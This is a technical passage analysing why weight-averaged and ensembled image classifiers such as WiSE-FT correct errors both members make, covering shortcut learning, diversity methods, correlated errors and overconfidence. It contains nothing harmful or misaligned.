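Lin and colleagues reported only the ensembles' overall accuracy on MultiColorMNIST, but they counted the FalseFalseTrue cases in their study of WiSE-FT. The two members in that study were the original CLIP model and the same model after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

### Two members from one model

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Pre-training makes an image's embedding more similar to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions. CLIP can then classify an image by finding the most similar caption in a set with one caption per class. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task's own examples. The similarities serve as logits, so the caption embeddings act as the last, linear layer of an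 ordinary classifier.

Fine-tuning starts from this classifier and trains it further on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, which cover 1,000 classes. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, using Wortsman and colleagues' settings. The two members therefore have the same design but were trained on different data. The MultiColorMNIST networks, by contrast, differed only in their random initialisation.

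Besides ImageNet's own test photographs, Lin and colleagues used five shifted test sets:

- ImageNet-V2 reproduces the original test set with new photographs.
- ImageNet-R shows 200 of the classes as paintings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches instead of photographs.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got wrong.

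The table gives the three models' accuracies in per cent, which Lin and colleagues took from Wortsman and colleagues. The last column compares the averaged model with the better member on each test set.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged | Gain over the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
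| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 | 5.7 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 2.4 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and by 9 on ImageNet-V2, the shifted set most like it. It lowered accuracy on the other four shifted sets, by as much as 13 points on ImageNet-A. The averaged model beat both members on all six sets. Its mean accuracy on the shifted sets was 4.9 points above the zero-shot model's, but part of that lead comes from ImageNet-V2, where the fine-tuned model was already 9 points ahead. The mean gain over the better member on each shifted set was 3.1 points.

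Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern with a larger CLIP model, whose gains on the shifted sets ranged from 0.4 points on ImageNet-R to 3.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. But for BASIC-L, a more accurate model that also learned from images and captions, the equal mix averaged 83.4 per cent on the shifted sets, below the zero-shot version's 84.1 per cent. A better-chosen mix reached 85.0 per cent.

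### Sorting the images into eight groups

Lin and colleagues sort the images into eight groups, one for each combination of right and wrong answers from the three models. This separates FalseFalseTrue cases, where both members are wrong and the ensemble is right, from cases where the ensemble and only one member are right. Wortsman and colleagues had earlier measured how much the members differ by counting only the images on which they disagree and one of them is right, which leaves out every FalseFalseTrue case.

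Lin and colleagues split the gain over the better member into two parts:

gain = (F − L) + (A − B).

F, L, A and B are all shares of the whole test set. F is the share of FalseFalseTrue images, and L is the share that both members classify correctly but the averaged model gets wrong. Among the images that exactly one member gets right, A covers those that the averaged model classifies correctly, and B covers those that the better member does. The formula is exact because the members can differ in accuracy only on images that exactly one of them gets right.

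L would be zero under output averaging, but weight averaging can misclassify an image that both members get right. Lin and colleagues found that L was about 0.5 per cent on every test set, or roughly 250 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. They reasoned that weight averaging must also correct some wrong answers by luck, and used L to estimate how often. The "FalseFalseTrue ratio" in their main results is therefore F − L.

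The paper describes the ratio as substantial on every test set and F as much larger than L, especially on the shifted sets. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the ratio was higher than the overall gain.

That is possible because the second part of the formula can be negative. Suppose that on 17 per cent of ImageNet-R images only the zero-shot model is right, and on another 5 per cent only the fine-tuned model is. These numbers are invented, but they match the 12-point difference in the members' accuracy. If the averaged model is right on images making up 16 of those 22 percentage points, it does one point worse on them than the zero-shot model. A ratio of 2.1 per cent would then leave a gain of 1.1 points, as in the table.

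The averaged model therefore gave the wrong member's answer too often on these two sets, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues' results for other mixes are consistent with this. When the fine-tuned weights made up 30 per cent of the mix instead of 50, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R and 2.4 on ImageNet-A, but fell slightly on ImageNet-Sketch. One passage in Lin and colleagues' paper names ImageNet-Sketch instead of ImageNet-A as a set on which A − B was negative. The main text and a later analysis both name ImageNet-A, which Wortsman and colleagues' results make more plausible.

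#### What the statements imply about the numbers

The accuracies and these statements give a lower limit on how common the cases are. The ratio must be above 1.1 per cent on ImageNet-R and above 2.4 per cent on ImageNet-A. Adding back the 0.5 per cent that Lin and colleagues subtracted puts F above about 1.6 per cent on ImageNet-R and 2.9 per cent on ImageNet-A. The zero-shot model is wrong on only 22.4 per cent of the ImageNet-R images, so both members can be wrong on at most 22.4 per cent. The averaged model must therefore have corrected at least 7 per cent of the images that both got wrong. The same calculation for ImageNet-A gives at least 6 per cent.

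Lin and colleagues single out these two sets, which implies that the ratio didn't exceed the gain on the others. If so, it was at most 1.9 per cent on ImageNet-V2, 4.3 per cent on ObjectNet and 5.7 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch. All these limits are approximate, because the sorting may come from a different training run than the published accuracies.

Ordinary rescues are also common. On 10.6 per cent of images, averaged over the five shifted sets, the zero-shot and averaged models were right and the fine-tuned model was wrong. That is more than the averaged model's entire lead of 9.2 points over the fine-tuned model. FalseFalseTrue cases look important mainly when the averaged model is compared with its better member, because ordinary rescues then have to offset the images that the better member got right and the averaged model got wrong.

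### Is the correction for chance large enough?

Subtracting L assumes that weight averaging turns wrong answers into right ones by luck as often as it turns right answers into wrong ones. There are reasons to think this overestimates the number of lucky corrections, and other reasons to think it underestimates it.

Any accidental change to a right prediction makes it wrong, but a change to a wrong prediction corrects it only if the new prediction is the one right class. If accidental changes were equally common among images that both members get right and images that both get wrong, they would therefore produce fewer corrections than losses, and subtracting L would remove too much.

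But accidental changes are probably more common among the images that both members get wrong. These tend to be hard images on which several classes, often including the right one, have similar scores, so a small disturbance can change the top class. If so, subtracting L would remove too little.

The proportions of the two kinds of image also vary from set to set. On ImageNet, the images that both members get right outnumber those that both get wrong by about 50 per cent of the test set (68.3 + 81.3 − 100 = 49.6). On ImageNet-A, the images that both get wrong outnumber those that both get right by 13.5 per cent of the set. Yet L is about 0.5 per cent on both, so the averaged model gets a larger fraction of the jointly correct images wrong on ImageNet-A (at least 1.4 per cent) than on ImageNet (at most 1.0 per cent). Accidental changes seem to become more frequent as the images get harder,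 which suggests that L is too small an estimate for the hardest images.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain all the FalseFalseTrue cases on ImageNet-A. If both members are right on between 20 and 36 per cent of the images, weight averaging would have to correct a jointly wrong image at least three or four times as often as it spoils a jointly correct one. That is possible, but only if random changes in the prediction led to the one right class far more often than to the wrong ones.

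Counting the cases under output averaging would avoid the problem, because L would be zero. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of the two CLIP models and found that accuracy followed a similar trend to the one with weight averaging, but they compared only accuracies.

### Do different shortcuts cause these cases?

Even a perfect count would show only that the members make different mistakes and that the averaged model corrects some of them. Lin and colleagues' evidence that the members use different features comes from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a class's score. They conclude from heat maps of a few example images that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models rely on different features, while the averaged model uses a more diverse set.

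A handful of images cannot show how common such differences are, or whether they are more common among FalseFalseTrue images than among others. The maps also show which region a model responds to, but not which feature it uses there. If two models both respond to a dog's body, one may be using its shape and the other its fur. The maps don't show whether a highlighted region is a shortcut or an invariant feature either.

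Lin and colleagues altered the patches in MultiColorMNIST, but they did not alter the photographs to test this. A direct test would take photographs that only the averaged model classifies correctly and change the suspected shortcut, for example by replacing the background. If the background had caused one member's mistake, that member should now predict a different class, and the other member should be largely unaffected.

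#### Mistakes without broken shortcuts

In the theoretical model, the ensemble has almost no errors to correct on in-distribution data. But the real members misclassify 32 and 19 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs, and FalseFalseTrue cases occur there too. These photographs follow the distribution on which the fine-tuned model was trained, so most of its mistakes on them must have causes other than distribution shift, such as classes that look alike.

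The zero-shot model never trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, so Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". Its mistakes may come from shortcuts in its web data or from the captions. The word "crane", for instance, can mean a bird or a machine. If a name misled the zero-shot model and a background misled the fine-tuned model, they would make different mistakes, which averaging could correct even though only the fine-tuned model's mistake involves a shortcut.

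#### When the members share an image encoder

Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last layer of the same CLIP model. In this case, the two members compute the same features from an image and differ only in how much weight they give each feature for each class. Averaging their weights is therefore the same as averaging their outputs, so L is zero.

The equal mix still beat the better member by 3.0 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 1.5 on ObjectNet and 1.2 on ImageNet-A. It gained only 0.1 points on ImageNet-V2 and lost 0.4 on ImageNet-R. The mean gain was 1.1 points, about a third of the gain when fine-tuning changed every layer.

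We would expect this if averaging helps more when the members' features differ more. But fine-tuning every layer also changes the members' accuracy and confidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. Even members that share an encoder can rely on different shortcuts if their last layers weight those shortcuts differently.

For the models with a shared encoder, Wortsman and colleagues examined the images on which the members disagreed. On every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, the averaged model's prediction matched the zero-shot member's more often than the fine-tuned member's. The zero-shot member also had a larger gap between its two highest logits under distribution shift, while the fine-tuned member had the larger gap on ImageNet. Each member thus tended to determine the prediction on the kind of data where it was more reliable. This explains part of the gain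 by cases where one member was right and outweighed the other, without any cancellation between two wrong answers.

### What does newer work on fine-tuning add?

Research on robust fine-tuning since then has mostly measured overall accuracy, so it is more useful for finding possible explanations of the gain than for estimating how many images both members get wrong.

One such explanation treats weight averaging as variance reduction. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, use an earlier formula for the expected out-of-distribution error of M models with averaged weights:

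error ≈ bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + a term for the distance between the members' weights.

The formula assumes that all members come from the same training procedure and therefore share the same bias. Its bias term doesn't depend on M, so averaging more of these members doesn't reduce the bias from shortcuts. The zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models come from different procedures, so their biases can favor different classes, as in the animal example. The formula therefore doesn't predict or rule out FalseFalseTrue cases in WiSE-FT.

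#### Similar gains from a single model

The averaged model's lead over both members means less if a model can also beat them without averaging. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiVE, a method that tries to preserve the relative positions of CLIP's embeddings during fine-tuning. For each of a set of reference images and captions, DiVE subtracts the pre-trained embedding from the current one, then adds a training penalty when these differences are unequal. This lets the embeddings shift together but makes it hard for them to move relative to one another.

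Suzuki and colleagues tested DiVE with the same CLIP model and the same five shifted sets.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 46.1 | 37.8 | 54.9 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 63.2 |

DiVE's mean was 63.2 per cent, close to WiSE-FT's 63.0 per cent. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, DiVE beat both the zero-shot model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one by nearly five points, although it is one network with no second member to cancel its errors. The comparison with WiSE-FT is not exact, because DiVE also trains the text encoder and uses additional captioned images, and because the zero-shot model scored 2.4 points higher on ObjectNet in Suzuki and colleagues' tests than in Wortsman and colleagues'.

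This suggests another way FalseFalseTrue cases could arise. Recognising a sketch of a particular dog breed may take both the class distinctions that fine-tuning teaches and the broad knowledge of images that pre-training provides. The zero-shot model may lack those distinctions, and ordinary fine-tuning may damage the broad knowledge. A model with enough of both could be right where the other two are wrong, without two opposing shortcuts. Suzuki and colleagues regard weight averaging as complementary to their method, DiVE, and report that DiVE can benefit from it too, so the two approaches need not work in the same way.

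#### More different is not always better

In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) found that members that had changed in more different ways during fine-tuning gained, if anything, less from averaging. They should have gained more if different features were all that mattered. The study took 70 CLIP models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, and merged the weights of all 2,415 possible pairs. Its merging rule stays closer to the pre-trained weights in layers where the two members' changes point in different directions.

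Many of the merged models were worse than the better member of their pair on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that merging improved results on both only when the pair's weight changes were well aligned, which they illustrate with the layers of one successful and one unsuccessful pair. When they chose models to average by this alignment, the averaged model was about as accurate as when they chose by validation accuracy.

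These pairs consist of two fine-tuned models, whereas WiSE-FT combines a fine-tuned model with its own starting point. The direction of a weight change is only an indirect sign of which features a model uses. Two networks may rely on usefully different shortcuts and still have weights too far apart to average well. Averaging the outputs of the same 2,415 pairs would help tell these possibilities apart, because it doesn't require compatible weights.

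## Do separately trained models rely on different shortcuts?

The two members of WiSE-FT make different mistakes because they learned from different data. In most ensembles of neural networks, the members share a design and a training set and differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and often the order of the training examples. Lin and colleagues assume in their theory that members use different features. Whether changing the seed is enough to make them do so seems to depend on how easy the features are to learn. If several are about equally easy, which ones a network learns depends on chance, but if one is much easier than the rest, every network tends to rely on it.

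### Learning one view and ignoring the other

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, make the best-developed case that seeds matter. They ask why averaging ten networks improves accuracy when the networks differ only in their seeds and each already fits the training data perfectly. Their answer starts from the fact that a photograph of a car usually contains several features, such as headlights, wheels and windows, that are each enough to recognise it. They call these features views. Some photographs lack a view, for example when the car faces the camera and its wheels can't be seen.

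Their simplest example has two classes with two views each. Both views of the true class appear in 80 per cent of the images. The other 20 per cent contain only one of them, with either view equally likely. Every image also contains one view of the other class, at a tenth of the strength. For instance, a headlight may look a little like a cat's eye.

A network first learns one view of each class, and its random starting parameters influence which one. This view lets it classify 90 per cent of the training images correctly: all those with both views and half of those with one. Training adjusts the parameters mainly in response to images that the network gets wrong or only narrowly right, so the images it already classifies correctly by a wide margin soon have little influence. The remaining 10 per cent are too few for the network to learn the other view from, so it memorises them using accidental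 details instead. It ends up classifying 100 per cent of the training images correctly and 90 per cent of new ones.

A second network has an even chance of learning the other view. The table shows what happens when a new image contains only one view of its class.

| Which networks learned that view? | Probability | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | Right, like both members |
| Only one | 1/2 | Right, because full-strength evidence outweighs a trace |
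| Neither | 1/4 | Wrong, because nothing supports the true class |

Combining two networks therefore cuts the error from 10 to 5 per cent, and adding a third would halve it again. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for many classes and a simple kind of two-layer network. With high probability, a single network's error rate is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, where μ depends on the data. The average of enough independently trained networks has an error rate of at most 0.01μ.

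All of the improvement in the table comes from its middle row, which describes an ordinary rescue. When neither network has learned the view in the image, there is no evidence to average. So the example gives a reason for members to differ, but it doesn't produce FalseFalseTrue cases. Those could occur with more classes, more views per class, and networks that each learn several views. A network could then have some evidence for the true class and still be wrong, like the digit classifiers in the colour-patch example. Allen-Zhu and Li mention a variation with more views per class.

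A missing view also differs from a broken shortcut, because hidden wheels aren't evidence for another class, whereas grass behind a dog can be evidence for a cow. But the mechanism doesn't require the learned feature to be reliable outside the training data. A network stops learning new features once it fits its training images, and it can fit them using a shortcut as well as it can using wheels.

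### Do real networks behave this way?

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Predictor | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 71.7% |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 76.9% |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one sum | 68.9% |
| One network trained to imitate the ensemble | 73.6% |
| Average of ten such imitators | 75.6% |

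The jointly trained sum has as many parameters as the ensemble but did worse than a single network, so size alone cannot explain the ensemble's advantage. The result fits the proposed mechanism, because once any part of the sum has learned a view that classifies an image, the other parts have little left to learn from that image.

The imitators learned from the ensemble's full output, such as "90 per cent cat, 10 per cent car", instead of the label alone. This output contains some information about views that a network would otherwise not learn. Each imitator was about two points more accurate than an ordinary network, but averaging ten imitators added two points, compared with five for ordinary networks. Averaging helps less when each network has already learned most of the views.

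In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether images contain several sufficient views. They froze a trained network up to a middle layer, whose channels each respond to some pattern in the image, and trained new networks on a fraction of those channels. For one network design, keeping an eighth of the channels lowered the accuracy of single networks from 76.1 to 69.2 per cent, but lowered the ensemble's only from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. They take this as strong evidence that the data have multiple views and that an ensemble collects them. However, the experiment restricted each network's input, so it doesn't show that unrestricted networks would learn different views. Their evidence for that is a set of heat maps in which ten networks respond to different parts of the same cars, but like the maps in the CLIP study, these cover only a few images.

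Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that variance reduction does not explain why ensembles help. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies of networks with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, yet averaging helped a great deal. On artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which have no separate views, accuracies varied more and averaging didn't help. The results on artificial data show that different seeds are not enough for averaging to help unless the data also have a suitable structure. The similar accuracies on CIFAR-100 are weaker evidence for their argument, since two networks can be equally accurate and still err on different images.

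### What if one feature is simpler than the others?

Chance can decide between the views in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory because they are symmetric. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* examines asymmetric features, some simpler than others. Besides the digits joined to photographs, it uses artificial datasets in which simplicity is defined exactly. A feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. If one class has low values of the feature and the other has high values, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six pieces.

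The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less reliable. One dataset had a simple one-piece feature that could identify the class at most 95 per cent of the time and 49 banded features that were each perfectly reliable. Fully connected networks of six sizes, each tuned over 180 combinations of training settings, reached about 95 per cent accuracy. When the experimenters scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained without the simple feature reached nearly 100 per cent, which shows that they could learn the bands.

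In other tests, where the simple feature was perfectly reliable, changing the optimiser or the scale of random initialisation didn't change the preference for it. But a network initialised with the parameters of one trained only on bands, the complex features, kept some of its reliance on them, although it also began to use the simple feature. This suggests that ensemble members with different pre-training may differ in ways that members with different seeds don't.

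The paper tested ensembles on two datasets. In one, all the features had five bands, so they were equally simple, and networks with different seeds relied on different features. The training set was small, and each network reached only about 75 per cent accuracy. The paper reports that averaging five networks improved this by about 15 per cent and averaging ten by about 20 per cent. It attributes the gain both to the wider set of features and to averaging out overfitting, so it is unclear how much came from the different features.

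The other dataset combined a simple but noisy feature with several reliable features, each with seven bands. Every network relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same examples. A single network was 75 per cent accurate, and so were ensembles of three, five and ten. The noisy feature determined the class for half of the examples and gave no information about the other half, so the best possible accuracy using it alone was 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75.

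Both tasks have two classes, so averaging cannot produce FalseFalseTrue cases, but the tasks do show when members come to share a feature. The paper suggests that ensembles improve in practice by combining several simple features, such as colour and texture, rather than by adding complex ones such as shape. If so, training with different seeds could lead members to rely on different shortcuts of similar simplicity, like the 32 colour patches in MultiColorMNIST. But if the background of a photograph is much easier to use than any other feature, every member would rely on it. The datasets exaggerate the contrast by design, and the paper's conclusions about natural data are conjecture.

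### Making members differ by design

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) tested larger changes than a new random seed by comparing pairs of image classifiers that differed in their settings, architectures, training objectives or datasets. The more the training methods differed, the less correlated the models' errors were. Two models that each had an accuracy of about 76.5 per cent on ImageNet reached 83.4 per cent when combined.

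A more direct approach is to control which features each member can use. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, some networks received only the outlines of objects, extracted by the Canny edge detector. Others used BagNet, a design that processes small patches of an image and therefore cannot use an object's overall shape. The table shows results for networks trained on 100 labelled photographs from each of the ten classes in STL-10. A correlation of 1 would mean that both members were right on exactly the same test images.

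| Members | Correlation | Accuracy of each | Ensemble | Gain over the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | 0.55 | 53.7%, 55.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 points |
| Two outline networks | 0.52 | 56.3%, 55.0% | 58.2% | 1.9 points |
| Standard and outline | 0.31 | 53.7%, 56.3% | 61.0% | 4.7 points |
| Outline and texture | 0.21 | 56.3%, 52.0% | 61.4% | 5.1 points |

Members that used different kinds of features gained more than twice as much from being combined. But the correlations are based only on whether each member was right, so they don't show whether two wrong members chose different classes. Together, the accuracies and correlations imply that both members were wrong on about 34 per cent of the images for the two standard networks, and on about 26 per cent for the outline and texture pair. The outline and texture pair therefore had fewer images on which a FalseFalseTrue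 case was possible. It also had more images on which exactly one member was right, and ordinary rescues among those could account for the whole improvement.

#### Difference without competence

Restricting a network's features usually makes it less accurate. In the same paper's ImageNet experiment, two standard networks scored 60.3 per cent each and 63.4 per cent when combined. A network that used softer outlines scored 51.9 per cent, and a texture network scored 52.6 per cent. Combining these two raised accuracy to 59.4 per cent, nearly seven points above the better of the two but still below a single standard network.

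A strong shortcut makes the problem worse, as in the Tinted STL-10 ensemble that scored well below its outline network. The tint depended on the class in the labelled training photographs and was absent from the test photographs. Before the test, each network trained further on its own predictions for untinted, unlabelled photographs. The standard network still did little better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, while the outline network could hardly detect the tint.

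The ensemble reached 44.3 per cent with the best of three combination methods, which takes the more confident network's answer. Averaging the two networks' confidences gave 43.5 per cent, nearly 14 points below the outline network alone, so on at least that share of the test photographs the outline network was right and the averaged ensemble was wrong. The two networks used very different features, but when they disagreed, the standard network was seldom right. Replacing the outline network with a texture network, which also depended on the tint, gave an ensemble accuracy of only 16.6 per cent.

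The paper had more success with co-training, in which each network labels the unlabelled photographs it is most confident about and both networks then learn from the combined labels. This raised the texture network from 13.5 to 55.3 per cent, because the outline network's labels contradicted the tint. The outline network hardly changed. On ordinary photographs, co-trained networks also became more alike in which images they got right, so they lost some of the difference that made them useful to each other.

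#### Training for disagreement

Other methods don't specify which features each member should use. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains models one after another. Each new model must fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the earlier ones on unlabelled data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains several classifiers on top of a shared network and pushes their predictions on unlabelled data towards statistical independence. It then uses a few extra labels to choose the best classifier, rather than averaging them all.

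The unlabelled data determine what kind of disagreement these methods produce. Suppose the first animal model relies on the background, and the unlabelled photographs include dogs on grass. A second model can correctly disagree with it by using shape. If the unlabelled photographs show only black dogs on floors, every useful cue points to "dog", so a second model forced to disagree with the first will be wrong.

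*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that both methods could do much worse when the unlabelled data moved away from a favourable mix, and that this mix was different for each method. Using the second-best choice of architecture and pre-training instead of the best also lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Yunis objects that such methods need information about the test distribution that may not be available in advance.

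### Are plain random ensembles hard to beat?

Yunis's method of training networks in rounds does not need this information. After each round, it finds the three strongest directions in each of the network's weight matrices and prevents the next network from using them. He tested the networks on images that joined digits to photographs. When he swapped the digits, the early networks got nearly everything wrong. The late networks got more than 60 per cent wrong when he swapped the photographs. They had learned the harder feature, but they were less accurate than the early networks on ordinary test images.

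On the larger image task, where the method did not help, Yunis combined the internal representations of ten networks, trained a new linear classifier on them, and tested it on a related task with out-of-distribution data. Ten networks that differed only by chance scored 29.8 per cent, ten from the new method scored 30.4 per cent, and a single network four times as wide as each member scored 25.1 per cent. The networks from the new method were about as similar to one another as those that differed only by chance. Yunis suspects they had learned rearranged versions of the same features, which satisfied the restriction without adding anything new.

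He then penalised similarity between the networks' representations directly, using a measure that doesn't change when a network rearranges its features. On images, this beat random ensembles by a substantial margin. In language modelling, neither this nor three other ways of encouraging diversity did. The image test trains a new classifier on all the networks' features, so it measures how much information they hold together. A richer set of features doesn't necessarily make the networks' errors cancel when their predictions are averaged.

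### Do language models share their mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two wrong answers chosen at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

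If two such models averaged their scores, at most 40 per cent of the questions both got wrong could become FalseFalseTrue cases. Shared shortcuts could cause this agreement, but so could a particularly tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Accurate models may look more alike partly because the questions they still miss are the ones with such problems.

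## What happens when one member is more confident than the other?

Members that make different mistakes can still fail to correct each other if one of them outputs much larger scores. In the animal example, the background model scores the brown dog (0.4, 0.6, 0) for dog, cow and camel, and the fur model scores it (0.4, 0, 0.6). If the ensemble weights the background model by a and the fur model by 1 − a, the combined scores are 0.4 for "dog", 0.6a for "cow" and 0.6(1 − a) for "camel". "Dog" therefore wins only if a is between 1/3 and 2/3.

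Larger logits act like a larger weight. If the fur model's logits were three times as large, (1.2, 0, 1.8), the plain average would be (0.8, 0.3, 0.9) and the ensemble would answer "camel". The fur model would still predict the same class for every image, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem. For this dog, the ensemble fails once either model's logits more than double relative to the other's.

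The worse the members' errors are, the less their confidence can differ before the average fails. If each member gives the true class a score of t and its own wrong class 1 − t, the average is correct only while the more confident member's logits are less than t/(1 − 2t) times as large as the other's. That limit is 4.5 for t = 0.45, 2 for t = 0.4 and about 1.2 for t = 0.35. At t = 1/3 it falls to 1, so even equally confident members produce a tie between the true class and the wrong ones.

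The average can stay correct under a larger imbalance in confidence when one member is already right. For the black dog on the grass, the background model wrongly favors "cow" with logits (0.4, 0.6, 0), and the fur model correctly favors "dog" with logits (1, 0, 0). The background model's logits would have to grow more than fivefold before the average changed to "cow".

### Scaling a whole network

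Lin and colleagues analyse this imbalance for weight averaging in their Proposition 4. Each model in their theory selects features and then applies a linear classifier to them. They multiply both parts of one member by λ, which multiplies its scores by λ² and raises its confidence without changing its predictions. For example, scores of (2, 1, 1) give the top class a probability of 0.58, and λ² = 5 raises that to 0.99.

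The proposition uses the paper's simplest example, in which each member has two invariant features and three shortcuts, and every feature adds one point to the class it indicates. Weight averaging averages the members' feature selections and their classifiers separately. The members share no features, and neither member's classifier responds to the other member's features, so the averaged network ranks the classes by the ordinary member's scores plus λ² times the confident member's scores.

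In the theory, each shortcut still indicates the true class with probability 1 − p, and otherwise indicates one of the three classes at random. The table shows accuracy at p = 0.9, where each shortcut therefore indicates the true class with probability 0.4 and each of the two wrong classes with probability 0.3. Lin and colleagues compare only two settings, equal scales and λ² above 5. The rows in between come from counting the cases the same way.

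| λ² | Accuracy of the averaged model |
|---|---|
| 1, or anything below 2 | 97.3% |
| Between 2 and 3 | 96.0% |
| Between 3 and 4 | 94.6% |
| Between 4 and 5 | 93.9% |
| Above 5 | 93.5% |
| Single member, for comparison | 86.5% |

The ordinary member can score the true class at most 5 points above a rival, which happens when all three of its shortcuts are intact. Apart from ties, the confident member's smallest margin is 1 point before scaling and λ² points after. So once λ² exceeds 5, the ensemble's prediction matches the confident member's whenever that member has no tie for its top score.

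The ensemble still beats a single member because the ordinary member breaks the confident member's ties. A single member is outright wrong in 5.4 per cent of cases, when all its shortcuts indicate the same wrong class. In another 16.2 per cent, the true class ties with a wrong one, and guessing between them lowers accuracy by 8.1 points. The ordinary member's scores reduce that loss to 1.1 points, but they can't correct any of the confident member's outright errors. Exact ties occur here only because scores are counted in whole points. With real networks, the less confident member could help only where the confident one's top scores were nearly equal.

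The FalseFalseTrue cases disappear much earlier. When the members score (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3), which are the brown dog's scores multiplied by five, the true class loses once λ² exceeds 2. But these cases, in which both members are outright wrong, make up only about 0.15 per cent of the total at p = 0.9, so nearly all the accuracy lost in the table comes from ordinary rescues that no longer happen.

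### How overconfident is the fine-tuned model?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so its predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* why neural networks tend to be overconfident. Large networks can memorise their training examples, and training then enlarges their weights because higher confidence in the right labels further reduces the training loss. How overconfident a network becomes depends on the training method, so members trained in different ways can produce scores of very different sizes.

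Lin and colleagues found a difference in confidence between the two CLIP models that WiSE-FT averages. The zero-shot model was well calibrated, but the fine-tuned model was overconfident, especially out of distribution. On ImageNet-A, it was right 37 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was above 70 per cent.

For the images that only the zero-shot model classified correctly, they also subtracted each model's highest wrong-class probability from its true-class probability. On average, the fine-tuned model's deficit was larger than the zero-shot model's lead, which helps explain why WiSE-FT too often repeats the fine-tuned model's mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because adding these differences applies to averaging probabilities, while WiSE-FT averages weights.

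Overconfidence is related to large scores, but a model can become overconfident on a new test set because its accuracy falls while its scores stay the same size. Unequal influence is not always harmful. The fine-tuned model should have more influence on ImageNet, where it is more accurate than the other model, but not on ImageNet-A.

### Fine-tuning for lower confidence

Lin and colleagues' remedy is balanced averaging, or BANG. They fine-tune CLIP with one or both of two existing techniques that discourage overconfidence, then average the fine-tuned weights with those of the zero-shot model as before.

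Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the true class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other classes. A network can approach a probability of 1 only by raising the true class's logit further and further above the rest. With 1,000 classes, the network reaches 0.9 when that logit is about 9 above the others, and raising it further increases the loss.

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent cow has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cow", so the loss penalises complete confidence in either class.

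The table gives accuracies in per cent on the shifted test sets. It also includes results for random colour changes to the training images, a common technique that did not reduce overconfidence.

| Fine-tuning method | Fine-tuned model, mean of five sets | Averaged model, mean of five sets | Averaged model, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (WiSE-FT) | 53.8 | 63.0 | 52.2 |
| Colour changes | 54.2 | 63.4 | 53.2 |
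| Label smoothing of 0.05 | 53.6 | 63.6 | 54.7 |
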